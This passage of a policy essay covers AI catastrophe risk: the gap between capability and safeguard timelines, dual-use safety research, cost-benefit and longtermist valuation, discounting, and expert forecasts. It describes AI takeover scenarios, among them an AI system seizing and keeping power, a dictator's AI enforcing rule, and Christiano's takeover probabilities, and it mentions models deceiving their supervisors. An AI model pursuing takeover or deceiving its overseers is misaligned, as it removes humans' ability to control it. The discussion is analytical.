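The model also supports a reasonable argument for faster development. Suppose the capability is due in four years and the safeguard in nine. If AI doubles the speed of all research, the capability arrives after two years and the safeguard after four and a half, so the gap shrinks from five years to two and a half. The chance of disaster falls to about 4.9%. But if only research on capabilities speeds up, the gap grows to seven years and the chance rises to about 13%.

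*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives a reason to fear that AI capabilities will advance faster than safeguards. Automated AI research could speed up work on both, but safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. An AI agent can try thousands of changes and keep those that raise a benchmark score, but there may be no reliable score for whether a model would deceive its supervisors. Safeguards such as laws and inspection systems also depend on human institutions, which may not speed up at all.

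### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Much safety research is only partly protective. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it better at following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. It also makes the model a better product, and the sales can pay for a more capable successor.

Nielsen and others argue that some safety work has plausibly brought superintelligence closer. AI companies reply that they have to build advanced systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen accepts this if the aim is only to align a company's own system, but he argues that the same work also leads to more capable systems that nobody has aligned, because small teams with modest resources can often surpass today's best systems within a few years.

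In the gap model, a project that brings the safeguard forward by a years and the dangerous capability forward by b years reduces risk only if a is greater than b. If a project brings the safeguard forward by one year and the capability by two, a five-year gap becomes six and the chance of disaster rises from 9.6% to 11.4%, even though the project produced real safety knowledge. Nobody can measure a and b precisely, but researchers can ask who else would use their results. A method for detecting hidden actions probably advances capability less than one that keeps an agent working reliably for a week.

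A laboratory may also take more risks because outsiders have made its work safer. *Notes on risk compensation* starts with a simple game in which the laboratory first chooses how capable a system to build, and outsiders then add safety work. In that game, more safety work always improves the chance of survival. It no longer guarantees an improvement if the laboratory can see the outsiders' work and build something bolder in response. Conditional commitments could help, provided the laboratory does not relax its thresholds whenever a new safeguard appears.

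### Tools for both attack and defence

A program that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them or criminals exploit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that defensive AI may therefore shift the balance towards attackers, sometimes unpredictably. Even if both sides get the same tool on the same day, the engineers still have to write a repair and get it installed everywhere.

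According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the software in critical infrastructure may go unrepaired for years or even decades. Some systems cannot be shut down for repairs, some depend on old programs, and some of the original developers have gone out of business. Biological threats can be worse, because a virus keeps spreading while researchers develop a cure.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that organisations that are slow to modernise will get only limited help from defensive AI, while attacks on them become cheaper and more skilful. It suggests that governments invest in tools that help outside suppliers repair their customers' systems faster. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda meant to inform funding, also includes faster repairs and AI tools that favour defenders.

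For such tools, the order in which people get access matters more than the order of invention. OpenAI took a similar approach when it limited GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. This head start is valuable if the group includes people who maintain vulnerable systems and who repair them before a comparable model becomes widely available.

### Disagreement about what is protective

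People can also disagree about whether a technology is protective. Nielsen's best example is Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield. It would have protected Americans from nuclear attack, but many analysts feared that a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side. Nielsen has found that thoughtful people often think it is obvious how to classify a technology, but then give opposite answers.

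Sandberg replies that people disagree more often about whether a technology is good than about what would make it safer. This is probably true of seat belts, but clearly not of the missile shield. Nielsen does not reject the principle, but he wants independent people with varied views to judge each line of research and reassess it as circumstances change. He also observes that the approach treats more technology as the solution to problems technology causes, which gives more power to those who build it. An outside panel could partly address this concern if it could recommend a law or a smaller project instead.

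Superintelligence is the most important disputed case. In 2002 Bostrom listed it among the technologies especially worth promoting. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that a superintelligence could help build defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Nielsen objects that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. He also suspects that such classifications reflect the fears of the time, since in 2002 more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about AI.

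Bostrom's argument has some force, because waiting adds risk if other technologies could destroy humanity in the meantime. How much force it has depends on the size of the risks. If, again for illustration, those other dangers amount to 0.1% a year and a safe superintelligence would end them, waiting ten years would add about one percentage point of risk. As far as survival is concerned, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from superintelligence itself by more than that.

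### Rivals who ignore the order

A developer that follows the right order may still face a rival that does not. *Thinking Out Loud* quotes Sandbrink and colleagues' warning that delay may be difficult unless one actor, or a handful who coordinate, leads the field. Frontier AI comes closer to meeting this condition than most software because it has only a few leading developers, but those developers do not yet have a binding agreement.

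Rivalry does not always lead to recklessness. *Safety Not Guaranteed* uses a strategic model to examine when states deploy a technology before they have learned to reduce its risks. The lagging state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable. This result does not extend to highly hostile rivals.

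The choice of protective technology matters a great deal because some kinds work only if rivals adopt them. An alignment method protects nobody from a rival that refuses to use it, and a substitute attracts a rival only if it is nearly as useful as the original. Defences do not need the rival's cooperation. For example, a repaired power grid is harder to attack, regardless of who built the attacking system or whether humans control it.

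This is the appeal of defensive acceleration, or "def/acc", an approach that *Beyond Defensive Technology* credits to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on it, because the defences would have to work in every area where an attack could be catastrophic. If there were ten such areas and each defence had an independent 95% chance of being good enough, the chance of all ten being good enough would be only about 60%.

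Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, thinks it plausible that no defence would work against some cheap and simple recipes for catastrophe. Whether a discovery is that dangerous can depend on what people have already invented, just as a germ is harmless to a population that is already immune. But if no defence is possible, the only protection is to avoid the research that leads to the recipe. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, defensive acceleration may still prevent some catastrophes, so the lack of a defence against others is a reason to combine it with limits on the most dangerous research, which rivals would also have to accept.

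## The argument for policy attention, and the value of preventing a catastrophe

Defensive technology costs money, and limits on dangerous research can also delay useful inventions. A government that considers either therefore needs some idea of what preventing a catastrophe is worth. The argument that policy should give weight to an AI catastrophe now has four premises:

1. The harm would be extreme and hard to reverse.
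2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. Acting now achieves something that waiting would not.
4. The costs of acting are proportionate.

The premises work together. Suppose that a catastrophe would cause a loss L, and that a precaution costing C would lower its probability by Δp. On an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, the precaution is worthwhile if:

Δp × L > C

The size of the harm determines L. Δp cannot exceed the probability of the catastrophe, since no precaution can remove more risk than there is. Acting now makes sense only if it reduces the risk by more than the same effort would later. Because the formula multiplies L by Δp, an enormous L can make up for a tiny Δp, which is why some people find the argument compelling and others distrust it.

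The main groups of critics attack different premises. Sceptics such as Chanda Prescod-Weinstein deny that the probability is high enough to worry about. Many of Miles Brundage's colleagues in responsible innovation doubted that anyone could prepare usefully for events decades away. Two other groups think the drawbacks of acting are too great. People concerned with present harms fear that a focus on distant dangers draws attention away from those harms and concentrates power, while advocates of faster development point to the benefits that caution would delay.

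Hardly anyone denies that human extinction would be terrible, but people disagree about how to value the harm, especially about whether to count people who would never be born. Cremer and Kemp, for example, object to basing decisions on expected value, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, when both numbers are so uncertain.

### When a harm is hard to reverse

A disaster can be extreme without being permanent. The existential-risk researcher Toby Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, but the chance of one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects at about 0.1%. On his figures, humanity would eventually recover from most such wars.

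In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) define a persistent state as a condition of the world that, once it begins, will probably last for an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest case, because humans are very unlikely to evolve again. They also describe an AI system that takes power from humans and keeps it, and a dictator who is the first to obtain superintelligence. The dictator's AI police and soldiers could put down any rebellion, and the dictator could eventually hand power to an AI system built to maintain the same ideology.

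Most estimates of the cost of a catastrophe count only deaths. The calculations below do the same, so they leave out part of what people fear from superintelligence, such as a permanent dictatorship that killed nobody.

### What people alive today would pay

Governments already put a value on protecting citizens' lives when they regulate transport and pollution. They use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. Economists estimate this by asking people directly, or by looking at what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

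Take a round $10 million and an American population of 340 million. A precaution that lowers the risk of all their deaths by one in a million is then worth:

340,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $3.4 billion

That is $10 per person. The precaution saves 340 lives on average, although in practice it would save either everyone or no one. The calculation leaves out future generations and the other 96% of people alive today.

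The American judge Richard Posner (2004), in *Catastrophe*, made an early case of this kind. He divided a government's yearly spending on preventing a disaster by what the disaster would cost, which gave the yearly probability that would justify the spending. *Reason* reported his example of a biological attack that kills 100 million Americans. At $7 million per life, plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering, the attack would cost $1 quadrillion. The government was spending $2 billion a year on prevention, which would be enough if the yearly chance of such an attack were two in a million. Posner thought the chance was much higher, so he wanted the government to do more.

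In *The Big One*, a review of the book, Parson (2007) agreed that catastrophic risks deserved more effort but thought Posner's method was weak. The ratio does not show whether spending would reduce the risk. If nothing can prevent a catastrophe, the right amount to spend on prevention is zero, however terrible it would be. Posner set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat. That was a reasonable guess in 2004, but it shows how quickly a list of serious risks can go out of date.

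### Whether the values can be multiplied

Posner himself doubted that the value of a life stays the same when the risk is very small. For risks below one in a million, he divided that value by 100, partly because people tend to ignore such small risks. Parson replies that people often overestimate small risks if they dread them or cannot control them.

The cut also leads to the strange result that killing a quarter of humanity counts as five times as bad as killing everyone. Posner valued the loss from an asteroid that killed all 6 billion people then alive at $600 trillion, even after doubling the deaths to allow for future lives. A smaller, more likely asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people was above his threshold, so he valued that loss at $3 quadrillion.

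Parson notes that standard models of how people value their own survival give a constant value per unit of risk once the risk is below roughly one in a thousand, which supports the $3.4 billion figure. Scaling that figure up to larger risk reductions is less reliable. At the same rate, cutting the risk by a full percentage point would be worth $100,000 per person, or $34 trillion for the country, roughly what the United States produces in a year. People cannot pay money they don't have, so the amount they would pay has to grow more slowly than the risk reduction.

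It also matters who creates the risk. The statistical-life method is based on what people would pay to be safer. If a laboratory imposes a new danger on them, one could instead ask how much money they would want in return for accepting it. The two amounts may be similar for a one-in-a-million risk of death, but many people would refuse any sum to accept a one-in-ten risk.

Another problem arises when society faces several catastrophes at once. Martin and Pindyck (2017), in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, build on their earlier finding that decisions to avert different catastrophes depend on one another. Suppose that averting any one of five disasters would be worth 30% of national income and cost 25%. Each project is worthwhile by itself, but all five would cost 125% of national income. The American Economic Association explains that removing one danger can also lower the value of removing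 another. If climate change were no longer a threat, society would be somewhat less willing to pay for asteroid defence, because the background risk would have fallen. A government therefore has to compare AI safety with its other precautions, as well as with doing nothing.

Simple multiplication also treats a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone as no worse than 340 separate deaths. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about extreme damage can matter more than this calculation suggests. People have too little experience of extreme events to put a firm limit on the damage, so the probability of an outcome may fall only slowly as the damage grows. If life is also valued highly, these extreme outcomes could dominate the cost-benefit analysis.

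William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, thought this argument had unreasonable implications. Bailey's *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk of total* reports Nordhaus's calculation that, under Weitzman's theorem, the world should pay $10 trillion to remove a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. By the method used above, removing that chance of everyone's death is worth $34,000 to Americans. Hardly anyone would defend paying $10 trillion. Still, Weitzman was right that the average of the known possibilities is a poor guide when nobody knows how bad the worst one is.

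### The case without future generations

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* applies standard cost-benefit analysis to AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear war together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their programme for the US government includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new germs, arms-control measures and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

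The calculation goes as follows:

1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so a catastrophe that kills 5 billion would kill an average person with a probability of at least 5/9.
2. The programme therefore reduces each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves about 181,500 of 330 million people on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the transport department's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
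4. If the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade and loses 7% of its value each year, it is worth $646 billion now.

The programme therefore passes the cost-benefit test even though each of these choices lowers its estimated value. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider other assumptions more realistic: $11.8 million per life, a discount rate of 3% a year and a programme that lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With these assumptions, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

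The least certain number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a global catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many versions of the world in 2025 that differ in whatever people are unsure about. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one version in a thousand. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but no experiment or historical record supports the estimate.

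The programme is also mostly about disease. By their estimate, AI safety and governance would account for up to $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in listed costs. On their cautious figures, spending $10 billion on AI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk, so it is unclear whether the spending would achieve even this small reduction.

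The evidence is better for pandemics. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. That benefit would justify the pandemic measures without a forecast of an unprecedented disaster. AI has not yet caused a comparable disaster on which to base the same calculation.

The AI measures in the programme also involve little sacrifice. Funding research on alignment takes money from other uses, but it doesn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. Parson drew a similar distinction between two other risks. Governments can tackle the asteroid risk by buying telescopes, but the only evident way to reduce the risk from a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth was to restrict the research. He thought that decisions to restrict research depended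 on what kind of society people wanted, and that small changes in very uncertain numbers could reverse the calculation. A ban on superintelligence would be such a decision, so a favourable calculation for safety research does not justify it.

### The longtermist case

Longtermists also count the people who could live later. Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, which prioritizes effects on the far future. They define the far future as roughly everything more than a century away.

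Their argument starts from how many people could live in the future. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, with 10 billion lives per century, about 10¹⁴ people are yet to be born. Settling other planets or creating conscious digital minds could raise the number enormously. They think any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴, but they also test their argument with lower estimates. An expected number is an average weighted by probability, so a small chance of a vast future can account for most of it.

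They then compare ways of spending $100. Insecticide-treated bednets save about 0.025 lives per $100 by preventing malaria. The table gives their estimates of the future lives that $100 would be worth in three areas of extinction or AI risk:

| $100 spent on | If 10¹⁴ lives are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing extinction-level pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
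| Reducing the risk from superintelligence | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the lowest estimate of future lives, only the spending on superintelligence does better than bednets, but its estimated cost-effectiveness has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, below the 1–10% they take from expert judgement. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would reduce that risk by at least 1% in relative terms. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

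The estimate is also from 2021, when the only major foundation focusing on these issues spent under $30 million a year on them. Greaves and MacAskill say this neglect is crucial to their argument. In November 2026 Anthropic alone was moving more than 100 people to safety and security projects, so another $1 billion may now achieve less. On the other hand, researchers can now study much more capable systems.

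The standard case for longtermism covers less than the name suggests. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) observe in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that it concerns a small set of risks and choices. Someone could accept it for AI safety and still make decisions about schools or pensions in the usual way.

### Objections to counting the far future

Many people think it is good to make people happy but there is no duty to create happy people. On this view, extinction is terrible for those who die, but the absence of later generations adds little or nothing to the loss. Thornley argues that every version of this position has implausible implications in some cases. Greaves and MacAskill say that strong longtermism fits many other moral theories, but Karri Heikkinen of University College London disputes this for theories that do not add up benefits across people in the way the argument requires.

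Public opinion on whether extinction is uniquely bad depends on how researchers ask the question. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. This rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when the researchers asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Parson would side with the majority who, without prompting, did not judge extinction uniquely bad, since he thinks the important threshold is the destruction of advanced civilisation rather than the death of the last survivors.

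Christian Tarsney has developed an objection about prediction. Even if safety work puts the world on a better path, some later event may cancel the difference. A natural disaster might have killed everyone anyway, for example. Suppose that this has a probability q each year. After t years, the expected share of the advantage that remains is:

(1 − q)^t

The advantage adds up to about 1/q years of benefit over all future years. That is about a century if q is 1% and 10,000 years if q is 0.01%. The benefit is therefore limited even if humanity could in principle last for a billion years.

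Greaves and MacAskill call the idea that effects fade in this way "washing out". They accept that the effects of many decisions wash out, but reply that extinction is a persistent state, so preventing it has lasting effects. That answer works well for extinction but less well for influence over laws or values, which later generations can change. Tarsney thinks the longtermist case may survive his objection, but that on some assumptions it depends on a small probability of an astronomically large future.

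David Thorstad, who also doubts that machine intelligence will explode, raises a problem about continuing risk. Suppose that each century of human life has a value v, and that every century, including this one, carries the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then:

V = v × (1 − r)/r

If people now remove a fraction f of this century's risk and later risks stay the same, the value rises by f × v. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life, because the next century is just as dangerous. A cut of one percentage point is worth a full century if the risk is 1% per century, but only five years if it is 20%. Someone who believes that humanity will always be in great danger therefore has less reason to value the far future.

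Longtermists can reply that the danger is temporary. If the risk fell to 0.01% per century after this one, survivors could expect about 10,000 more centuries, and getting through the present period would be extremely valuable. A safe superintelligence could lower the risk in this way if, as Nick Bostrom hopes, it protected humanity from other technologies. But the reply requires evidence both that this century is dangerous and that later ones will be safe. Thorstad's objection does not reduce the value of saving people who are alive now.

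Tiny probabilities raise a further difficulty. Suppose that one project will certainly save a million people, and that another has a one-in-10¹⁵ chance of making possible a future with 10²⁴ people. The second is worth a billion lives on average, so maximising expected value means choosing it. Many people would consider that fanatical. Under this rule, anyone who described a large enough benefit could claim priority over every ordinary cause. Greaves and MacAskill admit that their treatment of very small probabilities may be essential to their argument.

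The case for policy attention to AI involves two kinds of small probability. One estimate is that spending $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Governments act on chances of that size when they regulate road safety, so taking this one seriously is not fanatical. The estimate of 10²⁴ future people relies on possibilities, such as space settlement, that may be very unlikely. A government can act on the chance of preventing a catastrophe without basing its budget on those possibilities.

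### How far policy should follow longtermism

Shulman and Thornley, who are sympathetic to longtermism, think the longtermist argument would justify too much. If the loss of future generations outweighs almost everything else, even a tiny reduction in risk could justify extreme sacrifices. A government might pay researchers large salaries not to develop slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents would never leave. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for this. Shulman and Thornley argue that voters would reject such a government, and that longtermists also have moral reasons to respect what their fellow citizens want.

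Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should fund precautions that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and should also spend what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the additional spending would come to $1.65 billion a year, which they think could pay for extensive refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation. They expect this policy to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy would, because the best precautions already pass the ordinary test and further spending achieves less and less.

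That last claim is plausible for research funding, where the cheapest projects probably come first, but less convincing for limits on AI development. If the only effective precaution were a long and costly delay, present citizens might reject it even though a longtermist would accept it. A government could still give later generations some weight without giving them nearly all of it. It could, for instance, treat extinction as somewhat worse than the deaths alone would make it, and still refuse to cut medical care for a tiny reduction in risk.

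### Discounting and the end of growth

Economists often choose a discount rate with the Ramsey formula, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

- r is the yearly discount rate.
- δ (delta) is pure time preference, the rate at which a benefit loses weight merely because it comes later.
- η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.
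- g is the yearly growth in consumption per person.

The discount rate is δ + ηg, where δ is the rate at which we discount future wellbeing, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and g is the growth rate of consumption. If δ is 1%, η is 1.5 and g is 2%, the discount rate is 4%. Philosophers mostly argue about δ. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley hold that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. One common reason for a positive δ is that humanity may not survive to enjoy future benefits. But a policy that prevents extinction changes that risk, so an analyst who includes extinction risk in δ should lower δ when the policy succeeds.

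A more practical reason for discounting is that money can earn a return. At 3% a year after inflation, $1 billion becomes about $19 billion in a century and could then buy far more safety. That is a good reason to save for a problem that will still be solvable in a hundred years, but a poor reason to delay precautions against an event that would leave nobody alive to use the savings.

After t years, a harm keeps 1/(1 + r)^t of its original weight. The table shows what this does to the $3.4 billion value of a one-in-a-million cut in risk, assuming the same population and value per life throughout:

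| Discount rate | Weight after 10 years | Value of the cut | Weight after 100 years | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | $3.1 billion | 37% | $1.3 billion |
| 3% | 74% | $2.5 billion | 5% | $177 million |
| 7% | 51% | $1.7 billion | 0.1% | $3.9 million |

Discounting a benefit a century away at 1% a year rather than 7% makes its present value more than 300 times larger. An official could make almost any precaution against a distant catastrophe look worthwhile or wasteful by choosing the discount rate.

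The part of the rate that comes from growth, ηg, also fits a catastrophe badly, because it assumes that later people will be richer and that an extra dollar will matter less to them. In the example above, if growth stopped, the rate would fall from 4% to 1%. If consumption then shrank by 2% a year, the rate would be −2%, and a future loss would count for more than the same loss today. Extinction would leave no consumers, and so nothing for the formula to measure. Economists designed it to value small changes in consumption along an expected path, which a catastrophe would end.

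Even without a catastrophe, deaths should be discounted differently from lost consumption, because people will pay more to avoid dying as they get richer. If the value of a statistical life grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%, a future death loses only about 2% of its weight each year. Analysts who discount at the full rate but keep today's value of life therefore understate the value of preventing future deaths.

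### If the catastrophe may be a decade away

These disputes matter much less if superintelligence is close, as Alexandr Wang of Meta believes. A harm ten years away keeps about half its weight at a discount rate of 7%, and about nine-tenths at 1%. Most victims of a catastrophe that soon would be people already alive today, so a critic of longtermism would have nearly as much reason to prevent it as a longtermist.

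The AI estimate by Greaves and MacAskill can be used to show that the discount rate matters more when a catastrophe is further away, even without counting future generations. They assume that $1 billion would lower the risk by one in 100,000, which is worth $34 billion to Americans by the statistical-life method before discounting. If the catastrophe were ten years away, the benefit would be worth about $17 billion even at a 7% discount rate, far more than the cost. If it were a century away, the benefit would be about $1.8 billion at 3%, which still exceeds the cost, but only $39 million at 7%. Someone who expects the danger in a century therefore has to settle on a discount rate before deciding whether to spend the money.

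Longtermism would still affect how much a government should give up to reduce risk, because a person who values later generations will accept a longer delay or a higher cost for the same reduction. It would also affect how a government prioritizes between disasters that humanity could recover from and those that it could not. But a government that expects superintelligence within a decade can decide whether to fund precautions as cheap as safety research without considering the far future. That decision will depend mainly on whether the danger is real and whether the research reduces it.

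## How likely the catastrophe is, and how well anyone can know

The argument's second premise is that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not negligible. Estimating that probability requires forecasting both when very capable AI will arrive and whether it will then cause a catastrophe. These are separate questions, so someone can expect superintelligence next year and still think it will be harmless. Forecasts of arrival are much easier to check, because AI systems take new tests every month, whereas nobody has observed an AI catastrophe.

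### Three methods, and Brundage's trials of them

In expert elicitation, an analyst questions specialists systematically so that others can compare their judgements. In scenario planning, people explore possible futures to see how a particular decision would fare in each. In formal modelling, researchers write their assumptions as equations or computer code and calculate what follows. Miles Brundage tried all three on AI in 2017, and he is unusually frank in his dissertation about what went wrong.

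For the elicitation, Brundage and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk brought together about three dozen specialists in fields such as machine learning, cybersecurity and counter-terrorism. The participants discussed how people could misuse AI, then rated possible countermeasures for usefulness and practicality. They agreed almost unanimously on some and were deeply divided over others. The resulting 2018 report warned about machine-written text, a concern OpenAI raised a year later when it announced GPT-2. But the participants did not foresee that people would use face-swapping software for revenge pornography, which began at about the time the report came out. Brundage admits that the experts' agreement about what was plausible within five years could reflect either real knowledge or shared overconfidence.

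The scenario workshop had 11 participants, mostly white men with relevant expertise. They chose two uncertainties: whether countries and companies would compete or cooperate, and whether governments would treat AI as a security matter. Combining these gave four possible futures. Earlier discussions had tended to merge the two questions. Separating them let participants consider a world in which governments treat AI as a security matter and still cooperate, as they do in arms control. Participants spent so long choosing the uncertainties that they never turned their notes into full stories. Brundage had predicted that the exercise would make people less sure of their expectations, but their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 58.75 before the workshop and 58.59 after it. The group was too small for even a larger change to mean much.

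Nine participants also completed surveys, and their median estimate for the arrival of broadly human-level AI was around the middle of the century. They mostly agreed about how open AI research was at the time but disagreed about how open it should become. Two wanted complete openness, and four wanted research to be mostly closed. A survey can help separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about aims.

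The modelling was the least successful. Brundage and a software engineer, David Kristoffersson, tried to simulate what happens when AI developers share their research. Suppose one developer's capabilities score 10 and another's score 20. If they share everything, both might rise to 20, or to 30 if their knowledge does not overlap, or to different levels because one has better hardware. Nobody had worked out which rule was realistic. The simulation had so many adjustable settings that capabilities often shot up implausibly, and the two men never finished it.

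A simpler model from game theory was more useful. Some researchers had treated the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cutting corners whatever the other does. Brundage suggested that it might be a stag hunt, in which each side would rather be careful if the other is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each developer gets 4 if both are careful and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 3 and the careful one gets nothing. A developer that expects its rival to be careful with probability p then gains from being careful only if:

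4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), which means p > 2/3

This explains why it matters so much whether laboratories can check on each other. But the model does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is, because p is an input that someone has to supply. Scenarios do not provide probabilities either, so forecasters who want a number ask people for their judgement.

### When very capable AI might arrive

In autumn 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in California, conducted the largest survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When AI Impacts instead asked when every occupation could be fully automated, the 50% date was 2116. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many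 respondents had no settled forecast. Brundage notes that in an earlier survey in this series, people also gave very different answers depending on whether they had to name a year for a given probability or a probability for a given year.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of experts about AGI. Its demanding definition required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median date was 2050, assuming that agreement happens, so the two figures together imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not 50%. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

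Governments cannot use either survey to predict when superintelligence will arrive, and people who see the same evidence can give forecasts that differ by decades. The dates also don't measure danger, since a respondent who chose 2047 may have expected the outcome to be good.

### How likely people think a catastrophe is

The most careful attempt to estimate the danger was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. The other 80 were experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants forecast alone, then joined teams, argued for several months and revised their estimates. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on the long-term questions they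 rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. After months of argument, the two groups still disagreed widely. The experts knew more about AI, but people who fear AI may be more likely to specialise in its risks. The superforecasters had earned their better forecasting records on very different questions.

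AI Impacts asked about a broader outcome, extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the median answer was 5%. It asked a separate group of respondents about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. That is only one way the outcome could occur, so it should have received the lower number.

| Source | Who answered | Event | Median estimate |
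|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts | AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, at some time before 2100 | 12% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, at some time before 2100 | 2.13% |
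| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no date given | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Inability to control AI causes the same outcome, no date given | 10% |

The format of the answer can affect estimates even more than the wording of the question. In a study related to the tournament, members of the public who answered in percentages gave a median chance of a few per cent for human extinction from AI. Others answered in odds, alongside examples of very unlikely events, and their median was below one in a million. Most respondents had probably never thought about the question before, so their answers depended heavily on the scale they were given. Experts have thought about it more, but nobody knows how much the scale still affects their estimates.

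### Paul Christiano's lectures

Paul Christiano, who is more closely involved with the AI companies than most forecasters, gave a much more alarming estimate on 9 November 2026. In the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. He was speaking for himself, not for the board.

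He put the chance of takeover at "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way, though he does not expect them to do so. In a podcast published a week later, he said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, and both figures assume the same pace of development, these two forecasts imply that superintelligence arriving this soon would have about a 30% chance of taking over. He did not present them as a calculation himself.

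The one-year figure has risen quickly. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), dated 9 September, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that over roughly the same period he raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress will keep accelerating from 50% to about two-thirds. One reason was a test based on freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI systems did acceptable work on fewer than 2% of the jobs a year earlier and about 40% by November. He also said that AI had brought more progress in mathematics in October than in the previous decade. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he asks what would happen if machine learning advanced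 as quickly, though he accepts that it is messier and depends more on computing power.

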